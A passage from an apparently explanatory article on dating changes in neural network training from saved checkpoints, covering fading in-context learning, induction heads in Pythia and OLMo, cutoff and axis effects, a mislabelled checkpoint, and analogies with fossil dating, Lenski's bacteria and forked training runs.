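The team located the change by combining weights from different checkpoints of the same run. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved much as before, back to the end of the initial plateau. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and varied the second, behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint. The change therefore happened in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The induction heads in the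 second layer kept working almost unchanged, but as part of a different strategy.

The second layer of the finished model depended heavily on the first, which is odd because a single layer is enough to learn the final strategy. When the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, which determine where its heads attend, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%. This dependence could be a trace of the old induction circuit. But the researchers think the first-layer heads also do something useful in the final strategy, so the dependence would have been a weak clue for someone without checkpoints.

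In-context learning shares the second layer with the memory strategy, which helps explain why it appears. When Singh and colleagues trained a new model on data that only in-context learning could solve, its progress stalled for a long time. When they gave it the finished second layer from the original run, it learned quickly. That layer might have been useful only because the original run had once used in-context learning, so the team also tried second layers from a run whose data permitted only the memory strategy. Layers saved after about 10 to 32 million training sequences worked, while earlier and later ones did not. In-context learning therefore benefits from parts that also form as a model learns the memory strategy, as long as they have not become too specialised.

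A small mathematical model reproduces this mixture of help and rivalry. It learns four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, by reducing

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred lists are the correct values, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the next. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the memory strategy needs d, b and c, so both benefit as b and c improve. The last term, however, penalises having a and d at the same time. The constant μ is a disadvantage of in-context learning that remains even when a, b and c are perfect. In the simulation, d has 160 numbers and the other lists have 20 each, which makes d slower to learn. So a rises first, then returns to zero as d replaces it.

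If μ is zero, the faster strategy wins permanently. Singh and colleagues used this result to look for training data that would make in-context learning last. In the original data, the prompt contained a different drawing of the character to be labelled, which made the two harder to match. When they used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer model, although fading takes much longer in large models. The toy model therefore led to a successful intervention, in addition to fitting a known curve.

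Shared induction heads can't explain every case, though. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports similar fading in a one-layer transformer that never learned induction heads.

### From a general solution to a specialised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader explanation in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their two-layer transformers learned the regression task described earlier, where a hidden vector t determines how y depends on x in each prompt. This time the researchers used only M different vectors in the training data and varied M.

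A model can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard method that estimates t from the examples in the prompt and works for any vector. Or it can specialise in the M training vectors by taking a weighted average of them:

t̂ = Σ wₘtₘ / Σ wₘ, where wₘ = exp(−Eₘ / 2σ²)

Here Eₘ is the total squared error that vector tₘ makes on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A vector that fits the examples well gets nearly all the weight. This weighting gives the best possible predictions for the training vectors but poor predictions for new ones.

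| Training vectors (M) | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | The model went directly to the specialised solution |
| 16 to 128 | It approached ridge regression, then specialised |
| 182 to 256 | It ended between the two |
| 362 or more | It approached ridge regression and stayed there |

Models trained on 4 vectors and on 64 both ended up specialised. Only the checkpoints show that the model trained on 64 came close to the general solution before specialising. Someone who knew the number of vectors and had records of similar runs could have guessed this, but the finished model's predictions alone would not have been enough.

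Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a changing balance between accuracy and simplicity. They measure complexity with the LLC and use the Bayesian result that a small gain in accuracy justifies more complexity as the data grow. Ridge regression is simpler than specialising in 64 vectors but slightly less accurate, so it should be favoured early and the specialised solution later. With very few vectors, the specialised solution is both simpler and more accurate, so this explanation gives no reason for a detour.

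Their measurements partly support this. Among finished models that had specialised, the LLC was higher for larger M, and it overtook the value for ridge regression at about the M where the detour began. However, it stopped rising beyond 32 vectors, which the team had not expected. They estimated the LLC only in fully trained models, so they did not measure a model's complexity as it passed close to ridge regression. Their theory also implies that ridge regression should always give way eventually, but with 362 or more vectors it never did, and Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open.

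In a newer account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the specialised one rather than a separate, competing solution. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, applied kernel regression to almost the same task. Kernel regression uses fixed features, so it cannot build circuits, yet their theory predicts that it too will generalise and then specialise as the number of training samples grows. It first learns the average of the training vectors, then simple polynomial terms of the specialised solution, which together come close to ridge regression, and finally the complicated terms that tie it to particular vectors.

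Turnbull and Simon's experiments matched the theory up to 50,000 samples, and they calculated the rest of the curve. They also tested the idea in transformers, where removing the more complicated statistical patterns from the training vectors, without changing the number of vectors, substantially delayed specialisation. This shows that fading doesn't require competing circuits, though such competition may still occur in Singh and colleagues' character task, where exchanging weights between checkpoints revealed first-layer heads changing from one strategy to the other.

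### Fading in large language models

In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented this kind of fading in a large language model. They suggested that properties of language delay it. In their experiments, in-context learning lasted longer when there were more characters to memorise, or when some characters were common and many were rare. Language similarly has a large number of words, some common and many rare.

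The evidence described so far gives no clear example either. Biderman and colleagues write that language models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks, citing Yin and Steinhardt. But the induction heads that changed in Yin and Steinhardt's study became function-vector heads, which also use the examples in the prompt, so the models changed mechanism without losing the ability. The models Olsson and colleagues studied also kept their in-context gain until the end of training.

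One result does look like a partial loss. Xu's ablations imply that Pythia 1B copied random tokens with more than 10% accuracy when its induction circuit formed, at least twice its accuracy at the end of training. But this is a narrow, artificial skill in a single run, and the model may have become worse at copying from random text while still copying well from ordinary text.

If training on language merely delays the fading of in-context learning, the fading is most likely to appear in a small model trained for a very long time. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fits that description better than any Pythia model, and its checkpoints are public.

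## How checkpoint spacing and measurement thresholds limit dates

If a model lacks a feature at one checkpoint and has it at the next, the feature may have appeared at any step between the two. This range of possible dates is the dating interval. Researchers usually quote only its later end, so "the circuit formed at 6 billion tokens" often means that it had formed by then.

The intervals matter most when someone compares two events. If the first happened between a₀ and a₁ and the second between b₀ and b₁, the ratio of the second date to the first is between b₀/a₁ and b₁/a₀. The order is certain only if a₁ is no later than b₀.

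### A worked example from Pythia 1B

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu asked whether a change in a head's output comes before the head takes on its role. The measure was the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which a head's output varies from one text to another. If pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, the ratio is

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Variation along a single direction gives 1, and equal variation along ten directions gives 10. Xu compared this with the induction score, which has a cutoff of 50. These are four of the ten measurements for L4H4, the model's strongest induction head:

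| Tokens (billions) | Step | Participation ratio | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.134 | 64 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.536 | 256 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.073 | 512 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.291 | 3,000 | 48.1 | 171.8 |

Xu reports that the participation ratio rose about 12 times earlier than the induction score. This figure is 6.291 billion tokens divided by 0.536 billion, the later ends of the intervals in which the two rises occurred. If the ratio rose just before 0.536 billion tokens and the score just after 1.073 billion, the lead was only a factor of 2. If the ratio rose just after 0.134 billion and the score just before 6.291 billion, the lead was a factor of 47. The ratio rose first in either case for these measurements, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

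Another measurement in the same paper probably narrows this range. To calibrate the induction score, Xu also computed it at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), where the highest-scoring head already reached 125. Xu doesn't name that head, but if it was L4H4, the lead was between 2 and 16 times, and Xu's method would give about 4. Even if it was another head, Pythia 1B had an induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, about a third of the 6 billion that Xu gives for the circuit's formation.

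The calibration also shows that the size of the lead depends on the cutoff. Xu measured attention to random positions instead of the correct one, and at each of five checkpoints 99% of these scores were below about 2. With a cutoff of 2 instead of 50, L4H4 would have crossed it by 1.073 billion tokens. The lead would then be a factor of 2 by Xu's method, and anywhere from 1 to 8 after accounting for the intervals. Both cutoffs are reasonable, because a low one dates the first detectable trace of the pattern and a high one dates a strong pattern. But at the end of training, 33 heads scored above the random level and only 3 passed the cutoff of 50.

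Dating the participation ratio's rise also requires a cutoff, because the ratio fell by half after its first rise and then climbed to a new high. If we counted only values above 30 as a rise, the rise would occur between the same two checkpoints as the induction score's crossing of 50, and we couldn't tell which came first.

### Scores that stay close to a cutoff

A cutoff can also make a small change look like a large one. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a model with GPT-2 small's architecture on the indirect-object task, the one with John and Mary. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. To test a set, they ran the model on one prompt but replaced those heads' outputs with the ones from another prompt that had a different answer. A set passed if the model switched to the other answer on more than 95% of 2,048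 prompt pairs.

| Step | Score of the best pair of heads | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.958 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 0.937 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.944 | 3 |
| 350,000 | 0.940 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 0.963 | 2 |

The apparent gain and later loss of a head in the last column depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.90 would have given two heads at all five checkpoints. The best pair's score varied by less than 3 percentage points, and the model's accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The team also took its candidates from the 14 most influential heads in the final model, which is backward tracking, so a pair that included some other head might have passed at step 250,000.

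The number of prompts needed to tell whether a score passes a cutoff grows with the inverse square of its distance from the cutoff, so a score half as far away takes about four times as many. The team also tested a case where the best set's true score was half a percentage point too low. Trying every candidate on 100 prompts and accepting any that passed gave the wrong answer 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts still gave the wrong answer 16% of the time. Anyone who dates a feature by a cutoff should therefore show the underlying curve, and preferably the dates that other cutoffs would give.

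### Features that come and go

Dating a feature to an interval between checkpoints means assuming that it appeared once and stayed. A feature that is absent at two successive checkpoints may still have been present between them.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a temporary behaviour of this kind. Early in training, Pythia models for a time prefer the repeated name on the indirect-object task, so they do worse than random guessing between the two names, even as their loss on ordinary text keeps falling. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that later suppresses the repeated name does little to suppress it during this period, so this early dip in performance is hard to infer from the finished circuit.

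Pythia's checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, were too far apart to follow the dip closely. The researchers therefore trained a new 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. According to Dahiya and Blondin's *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (2026), the low point came at step 2,850. A study that sampled only steps 1,000 and 10,000 could miss the dip entirely.

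Researchers can also mistake one odd reading for an event. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether pushing a model's internal activity in a direction that carries the answer would improve its output, using six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this worked at step 8,000, with a z-score of 2.49, but not at step 4,000 or step 16,000. With 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, chance alone should produce about one z-score above 2, assuming a normal distribution. Xun acknowledges that eight checkpoints can't resolve this apparent pulse. Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 7,000 and 9,000 would be easy to test next.

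### Two events in one gap

In Xu's sample of checkpoints, Pythia 1B's induction circuit, its first attention sinks and most of its previous-token heads all appeared between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. Their order is therefore unknown, and Xu attributes the coincidence to the spacing of the checkpoints. The public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 might separate them. But using every public checkpoint isn't always enough. Li found two changes that both happened mostly between the consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000.

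The remaining option is to train again and save more often. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied how training on some tokens affects the loss on others, and whether this influence changes as induction heads form. The public Pythia checkpoints were too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the team trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. This gave about 200 checkpoints, compared with 31 in the public series over the same steps. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens rose sharply.

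The new model saw the same text in a different order and trained on different hardware. Its dates are good evidence of what the training recipe tends to produce, but they can't fill the gaps in the original run's history. Dahiya and Blondin measured how far their own rerun differed from the official model. At step 1,000, the losses differed by 0.287, which means one model gave the correct token about a third more probability on average. From step 2,000 onwards, the gap was at most 0.056. A run forked from the original step-512 checkpoint, with the same optimiser state and data order, would probably stay closer.

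In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model several times, and in each run they spent 500 steps giving four times the usual weight to tokens that complete a repeated pattern. Doing this within the first 1,500 steps delayed or disrupted the induction heads. Starting at step 2,000 changed little, while starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form at about step 5,000 instead of 7,000. Someone who timed such a change using a date that was wrong by 3,000 steps could therefore get the opposite of the intended effect.

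### Before the first save

For the earliest events, the dating interval may stretch back to the start of training. Xu lists the first public checkpoint of each model after its random initial weights:

| Model | First save | Tokens by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | step 1 | 2 million |
| OLMo 1B | step 1,000 | 2 billion |
| OLMoE | step 5,000 | 20 billion |

OLMoE's first checkpoint, saved at 20 billion tokens, contains strong induction heads, so we know only that they formed before then. For comparison, Pythia 1B was 7% of the way through its training at 20 billion tokens.

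Xu reports that OLMoE's induction circuit formed 21 times earlier in training than the point at which half its heads were attention sinks. The share of sinks passed half somewhere between 104 billion tokens, when it was 42%, and 419 billion, when it was 51%. The circuit therefore formed at least 5 times earlier, and the checkpoints set no upper limit on that ratio. In OLMo, the reported ratio of 11.5 could be anything from 5 to 26, so the induction circuit clearly came first in both models.

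### How the axis affects suddenness

Graphs of training often use a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling of the amount of training takes up the same width. An event that starts at t and lasts for d tokens has a width proportional to

log((t + d) / t)

On a logarithmic axis, a change that lasts 5 billion tokens is therefore about 37 times wider if it starts at 1 billion tokens than if it starts at 100 billion, so the later change will look sudden. On a linear axis the two would have the same width, but in a long run both would be so narrow that they looked sudden.

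The spread of attention sinks is a good example. Xu describes it as a sharp phase transition in OLMo and a gradual ramp in OLMoE. The steepness of each rise can be calculated in both ways:

| Model | Tokens (billions) | Share of heads that are sinks | Rise per billion tokens | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | 7.4% to 70.3% | 0.43 points | 54 points |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 | 3.5% to 42.2% | 0.46 points | 16 points |

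Per token, the "gradual" rise was slightly faster than the "sharp" one. Xu's conclusion that the architecture changes the shape of the transition therefore depends on using a logarithmic axis. That choice makes sense when learning slows down during training, but a linear axis is also valid. Both rates are also averages. OLMo's gap covers 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's entire training, and the change could have happened evenly across it or within a small part of it.

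The stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in the local learning coefficient also depend somewhat on whether training steps are plotted on a logarithmic or an ordinary axis. The choice doesn't affect where the slope is exactly zero, but they also accepted slopes close to zero. At step t, the slope is t times larger on their logarithmic axis than on an ordinary one, so the coefficient has to change much less per step late in training than early on to count as a plateau.

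### A wrong file in the Pythia 1B series

Dates also depend on each file containing the weights from the step on its label. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) found in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that the Pythia 1B checkpoint labelled step 116,000 holds weights from a different training run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, but those labelled 116,000 don't fit between them. The 116,000 file is the only 1B checkpoint that went through a different release process. It has been wrong since its first upload, and users can't repair it.

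The file was originally missing. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, yumpus reported this to EleutherAI, along with ten missing files from the 12-billion-parameter model. A maintainer replied that the 12B files were now available and that the 1B file would follow. EleutherAI's *pythia-1b* file list shows that the weights arrived about a year after the first files for that checkpoint. This would explain the separate release process, but not which run the weights came from. Missing files also widen dating intervals. The 12B model had a gap of 4,000 steps between checkpoints, instead of the 1,000 users would have expected, until the maintainer uploaded steps 49,000 to 51,000.

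How much the wrong file matters depends on what a study measures. A study that measures each checkpoint separately gets one bad point at about 243 billion tokens, which can't affect the date of anything that happened early in training. A study that measures changes between neighbouring checkpoints gets two wrong changes out of 153. Wang and colleagues used the five previous changes to predict movement over the next five checkpoints, so the file spoiled 7 of their 123 starting points. They excluded the affected measurements and left the 1B model out of their comparisons between model sizes.

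Xu's sample doesn't include step 116,000, and neither do the three checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues used for their crosscoder. Ji, Wang and Sun compared neighbouring checkpoints across all 154 saves in their study of bracket matching, so their data contain the two wrong changes unless they replaced the file. Even if both of the measures they compared had their largest jumps at those two changes, this would add only about 0.04 to a rank correlation over 153 changes. Their median correlation was 0.51, so their main result should still hold.

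It is safest to check the files first. Xun computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every checkpoint and found a copy of the Pythia-2.8B series in which files with different step labels held the same weights. Such duplicates would make it look as if the model had stopped changing for a time. But hashes would not reveal the fault in the 1B series, because weights from another run have their own distinct hash. Comparing each checkpoint's weights with those of its neighbours would catch it, since the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are much closer to each other than either is to the file between them.

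## Checkpoints compared with the fossil record

Palaeontologists studied incomplete records of the past long before training checkpoints existed, and they have developed ways to judge what the gaps might hide. Saphra's essay in The Gradient compared trained networks with evolved organisms, but it is just as useful to compare checkpoints with fossils in terms of what each record preserves and when, how researchers date it, and whether anyone can rerun the history.

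In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin called the lack of intermediate forms in the rocks perhaps the gravest objection to his theory. If species changed gradually, countless intermediate forms must once have existed, but geologists had found few of them. Darwin answered that the record is extremely incomplete. He described it as "a history of the world imperfectly kept", of which only the last volume survives, with only a few lines left on each page.

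### What each record preserves

Most fossils are of shells, bones and other hard parts, though a few sites, such as the Burgess Shale in Canada, preserve soft-bodied animals. Even hard parts decay if they lie on a seabed where no sediment is accumulating. A checkpoint has no such bias, because it contains every weight, including those whose function nobody knows yet.

The gaps in the fossil record also depend on the history being recorded. Darwin argued that thick, fossil-rich deposits form mainly while the seabed is slowly sinking, and that waves wear them away when the land rises. Rising land also creates new habitats, so he expected new species to arise mostly during the periods that leave no record. Most checkpoint schedules are fixed in advance, so their gaps don't depend on what the network is learning. Developers who save only at the end of each training stage face a problem more like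 Darwin's, because a network may change fastest just after a new stage begins.

Gaps in rock can also be invisible. In Nova Scotia, geologists found upright fossil trees and ancient soils at 68 different levels within 1,400 feet of rock. Each level marked a long interruption. Darwin pointed out that nobody would have suspected these interruptions if the trees had not survived. A missing checkpoint, by contrast, is obvious from the step numbers on either side.

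The two records also differ in how researchers date them. Huss writes in *Paleontology* that the traditional geological time scale gives only the relative order of events, while radiometric dating, which uses the decay of radioactive elements, gives absolute ages. A checkpoint comes with its exact training step, so only events between two saves have uncertain dates.

Finally, Sober and Steel (2013) point out in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* that a fossil may come from an ancient relative of living organisms rather than an ancestor of any of them. Every correctly labelled checkpoint, however, is a direct ancestor of the final model. The mislabelled file in the Pythia 1B series is misleading in the same way as a fossil relative mistaken for an ancestor.

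### First and last finds

Not finding a fossil is weak evidence that a species didn't exist, as Darwin learned from his own work on barnacles. Barnacles that attach directly to rocks are common worldwide, and even a fragment of their shell is easy to recognise. Since nobody had found one in rocks older than the Tertiary period, he concluded in print that the group first appeared then. Soon afterwards, the palaeontologist Bosquet sent him a drawing of an unmistakable specimen from Belgian chalk that predates the Tertiary.

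The same thing happens at the other end of a species' history. The last known fossil of a species is almost always older than its extinction. This is called the Signor-Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, who described it in 1982. The coelacanth, an extreme case, seemed to have died out with the dinosaurs until someone caught a live one in 1938.

The effect can make a sudden mass extinction look gradual. If a hundred species die out on the same day, the last fossils of the common ones will date from shortly before, while those of the rare ones may be much older. *Forty years later*, a 2023 review of the five largest mass extinctions, describes such events as smeared back in time. *Macrofossil evidence for a rapid and severe Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction in Antarctica* (2016) tested for this effect at the boundary where the dinosaurs disappear. Most of the most common molluscs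 vanished immediately below the boundary, which suggests the apparent earlier decline came from rare species with incomplete records.

### How long a species may have outlived its last fossil

The spacing of the known fossils gives some idea of how much is missing. If a species turns up again and again with short gaps, it is unlikely to have survived for a long time afterwards without leaving a trace. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, derived a formula for how far to extend the observed range:

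extension = R[(1 − C)^(−1/(H − 1)) − 1]

R is the time between the first and last finds, H is the number of fossil horizons (layers in which the species occurs), and C is the confidence level. For ten horizons spanning 9 million years, the extension at 95% confidence is 9 × (0.05^(−1/9) − 1), or about 3.6 million years.

The formula follows from assuming that fossils are scattered at random. Given the first find, each of the other nine is then equally likely to come from any time between that find and the extinction. For the species to have outlived its last fossil by more than 3.6 million years, all nine would have to fall within the first 72% of that period. The chance of this is 0.72⁹, or about 5%.

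The best single estimate of the extinction date is much closer to the last fossil. Strauss and Sadler showed that adding the average gap between finds, here 1 million years, to the date of the last fossil gives an estimate that is neither too early nor too late on average. The 95% extension depends heavily on the number of horizons. It is 19 times the observed range with two horizons and 3% of the range with a hundred.

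The 95% describes how often, over many cases, the method produces an interval that contains the true extinction date. It is not the probability that one particular species died out within the interval. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian methods and an assumption about which dates were plausible beforehand.

The main assumption is that finds are random, which requires that preservation and collecting were about equally good throughout the period. Strauss and Sadler checked this for 13 ammonite ranges from Seymour Island in Antarctica. The rock there is much the same from bottom to top, and collectors could take only what lay on the surface because the ground was frozen. The gaps between finds roughly followed the pattern expected by chance. Later mapping near the top of the ranges revealed ammonites above their previous limits, as the Signor-Lipps effect would suggest.

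Many deposits are less uniform. *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges with nonrandom distributions of fossil horizons* describes a more general method that uses an estimate of how likely fossils are to survive and be found at each level. The simple formula can also give very wide intervals. In simulations reported in *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* (2021), its intervals were about ten times wider than those of a reference method when fossils were rare, and almost twice as wide when fossils were common.

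Applying the formula to scheduled checkpoints would be a mistake. Suppose an attention head passes a test for induction at ten checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 10,000, and fails at step 11,000. The formula would extend the head's range by about 3,600 steps, to step 13,600, but the failure shows that the head lost the behaviour within 1,000 steps of its last success. The formula ignores negative results because a species may have been alive when a rock layer without its fossils formed. A test on a checkpoint examines the whole network, so a negative result is much stronger evidence that the behaviour is absent, provided that the test can detect it.

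A fixed schedule of checkpoints can hide a cycle that enough random samples, such as fossil finds, would reveal. If something in the network rises and falls at the same interval as the saves, every checkpoint will record it at the same point, and it will look constant.

### Does the past leave enough traces?

Palaeontologists can reconstruct some events with great confidence despite these gaps. The philosopher Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, explains this by an asymmetry in time that David Lewis had described. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, pumice, gases and masses of basalt, and any one of countless small samples of this debris is enough to infer the eruption. Predicting an eruption is much harder because eruptions depend on many conditions, some of them unknown.

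Cleland compares historical scientists to detectives. They propose several explanations for the traces they have and then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others. Researchers had blamed the extinction of the dinosaurs on disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. Then they found large amounts of iridium, which is rare at the Earth's surface. Meteorites and the Earth's interior both contain it, so the likely explanations narrowed to an impact or volcanoes. Shocked quartz then favoured the impact, because no known volcanic process could have made so much of it. Linking the impact to the extinction also required evidence that the dinosaurs had died out quickly at around the same time.

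*Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) objects that even if the present contains enough traces to determine what happened, we may be unable to find out. The traces might be too faint to detect, for example, or nobody might know how to interpret them.

Sober and Steel ask how quickly traces disappear. Someone with perfect knowledge of the present could work out the past exactly if each present state could have come from only one past state. Deterministic laws of nature aren't enough, because two different pasts may lead to the same present. If the process involves chance, the present may still provide evidence about the past, but usually less as time passes.

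Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1. A system in state 0 has a 96% chance of being in state 0 at the later time, and a system in state 1 has a 98% chance of still being in state 1. Observing 0 at the later time is therefore 48 times as likely if the earlier state was 0 as if it was 1 (0.96/0.02), which is strong evidence that the earlier state was 0. If the same process repeats ten times, the ratio falls to 4.5, and after fifty repetitions it is 1.14, which is almost no evidence.

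This is an instance of a general theorem. The information that the present contains about the past shrinks towards zero exponentially fast if the next state depends only on the current one, the chances of moving between states stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the system doesn't move in a fixed cycle.

Neural network training doesn't clearly meet these conditions. The size of the updates usually changes during training, and a network may enter a region of parameter space that it never leaves. Sober and Steel describe a biological case in which this kind of trapping preserves information about the past. Suppose two variants of a trait, A and B, spread by chance alone, with no new mutations, until every individual has A. That outcome is at least 20 times as likely if everyone already had A at some earlier time as it would be if only 5% did, however long ago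 that was.

A second theorem in their paper, the data processing inequality, needs fewer assumptions. If an early state affects the final state only through an intermediate one, the final state can't contain more information about the early state than the intermediate one does. A checkpoint is such an intermediate state if it includes everything that affects the rest of training, such as the optimiser state and the position in the data. Such a checkpoint at step 20,000 must be at least as informative about step 1,000 as the final weights are.

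Sober and Steel also found that a trait that spread because it was useful is weaker evidence about a population's past than one that spread by chance, because selection would have favoured the useful trait from many different starting points. Darwin had reasoned similarly about ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins because both swim, so their fins are poor evidence that they are related, while a shared feature with no use is much better evidence. By the same logic, a circuit that training strongly rewards is poor evidence of how a network developed. For example, the Fourier algorithm appeared in networks both with and without grokking.

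### What weight decay erases

Useless features may be the best evidence, but they are also what weight decay tends to remove. Suppose weight decay shrinks a weight by 0.1% a step and nothing else changes it. After 10,000 steps, the share that remains is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 0.0045% of the original size. The result depends strongly on the rate. At 0.001% a step, the weight would keep about 90% of its size.

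Anyone who knew the rate at which a weight shrank could multiply it back up, so information about its starting value is lost only when other changes swamp what remains. If a weight starts at 1 and each step also adds a random change with a typical size of 0.0001, the accumulated changes will typically be about 0.0022 after 10,000 steps. That is about 50 times larger than what remains of the original weight, so we could learn almost nothing about the starting value from the final one.

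Weights that the network still uses don't fade like this, because training keeps restoring them. Weight decay therefore mainly erases solutions that the network has abandoned, such as the memorised answers in the grokking experiments. Researchers who study a network's past are often most interested in finding these abandoned solutions.

Cleland illustrates her argument with the difficulty of a perfect crime. The criminal has to remove every trace separately, since wiping away a footprint doesn't remove a fingerprint. But weight decay shrinks all the traces in a model's weights at once, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the argument to final weights. The argument works better for a training run as a whole, which may also leave logs, test results and checkpoints that later updates can't alter.

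### A virus family tree with a known answer

Biologists have tested their methods for reconstructing the past on a history they created themselves. In 1992, David Hillis and colleagues did this with T7, a virus that infects bacteria. According to Macmillan's textbook account, they divided a single culture into two lineages and kept one as an outside reference. They divided the other in two, then divided each new lineage again every 400 generations until there were eight. A chemical in the cultures raised the mutation rate so that the viruses would differ about as much as the organisms biologists usually compare. The team saved virus samples at every branching point.

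They then gave genetic data from the nine final lineages to other researchers, who knew neither the true family tree nor the ancestors' genetics. These researchers reconstructed the branching order exactly. They were very unlikely to do this by chance, because eight lineages can form 135,135 different family trees in which every branch splits in two. They also correctly inferred more than 98% of the ancestral positions.

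Researchers could test claims about a network's past in the same way, by keeping the checkpoints hidden from whoever studies the final weights.

This success is less encouraging for neural networks, because the researchers had nine descendants to compare, whereas a finished network is usually the only descendant of its earlier states. The viruses had also evolved in a way that made reconstruction easier. Bull (2003) reports that mutations in these lineages became permanent largely regardless of their effect, and that many were harmful, so they served as nearly neutral markers of ancestry. Changes to a network's weights are not neutral, because each update is meant to reduce the loss.

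### Restarting evolution from frozen bacteria

Reconstruction can show what probably happened, but not whether it had to happen. Biologists have studied that second question by restarting evolution from stored samples. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, and every 75 days, or about 500 generations, they freeze the rest (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*).

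These frozen samples are more like checkpoints than like fossils, because the bacteria can be revived.

| | Fossils | Frozen bacteria | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What survives | Mostly hard parts | Living cells | All the weights, sometimes the optimiser state |
| When | When conditions allow | Every 500 generations | Usually at scheduled steps |
| Dating | Rock layers and radioactive decay | Number of generations | Number of steps |
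| Rerunning | Impossible | Possible, with new random mutations | Possible, with the same or different data |

The bacteria live on glucose. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. National Geographic's *a new step in evolution* (2008) reports that after 33,127 generations, one of the flasks turned cloudy because its bacteria had begun to feed on citrate. The frozen samples showed that citrate users had existed by generation 31,500.

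Citrate use could have taken so long to evolve for two reasons. It might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Or an earlier mutation might have made it possible, in which case it depended on this population's particular history. The frozen record fits both explanations, because in either case it would contain no citrate users for a long time before the first ones appeared.

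In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether a single rare mutation was enough for bacteria to evolve citrate use. They restarted the population from samples taken at different times. If one mutation were enough, early and late samples should evolve citrate use equally often. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes three sets of these replays, and in all of them citrate use evolved much more often from later samples.

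No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 bacteria from the first 15,000 generations. Blount and colleagues concluded that some change by generation 20,000 had made citrate use more likely to evolve. They also ruled out the simplest alternative, that the later bacteria had a higher overall mutation rate.

The replays didn't identify the earlier change that made the outcome more likely. Ten years later, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues wrote in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that the genetic or ecological events responsible were still not fully known. A replay can therefore show roughly when an outcome became more likely without showing why.

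### Restarting a training run

A forked run of a neural network works in much the same way. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to find out how long the random order of the training data continues to affect the outcome. (The study also varied the random alterations that image classifiers often receive, such as cropping.)

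1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train each to the end with a different data order.
3. Mix the final weights W₁ and W₂ in varying proportions, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1.
4. Find the highest error among these mixtures and subtract the average error of the two finished networks.

If the difference is close to zero, the two networks lie in the same low-error region, with no barrier on the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues counted differences of up to 2 percentage points as close to zero and averaged the results over nine combinations of runs.

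When the copies separated at the start of training, they ended up in different regions for all but the smallest type of network, and the error between those regions rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that separated later ended up in the same region. This happened from 2,000 steps (3% of training) onwards for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and from 20% of the way through training for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet collection.

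Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this on two of the smaller networks by training every copy for a full-length run, whatever step it started from, and found the same pattern.

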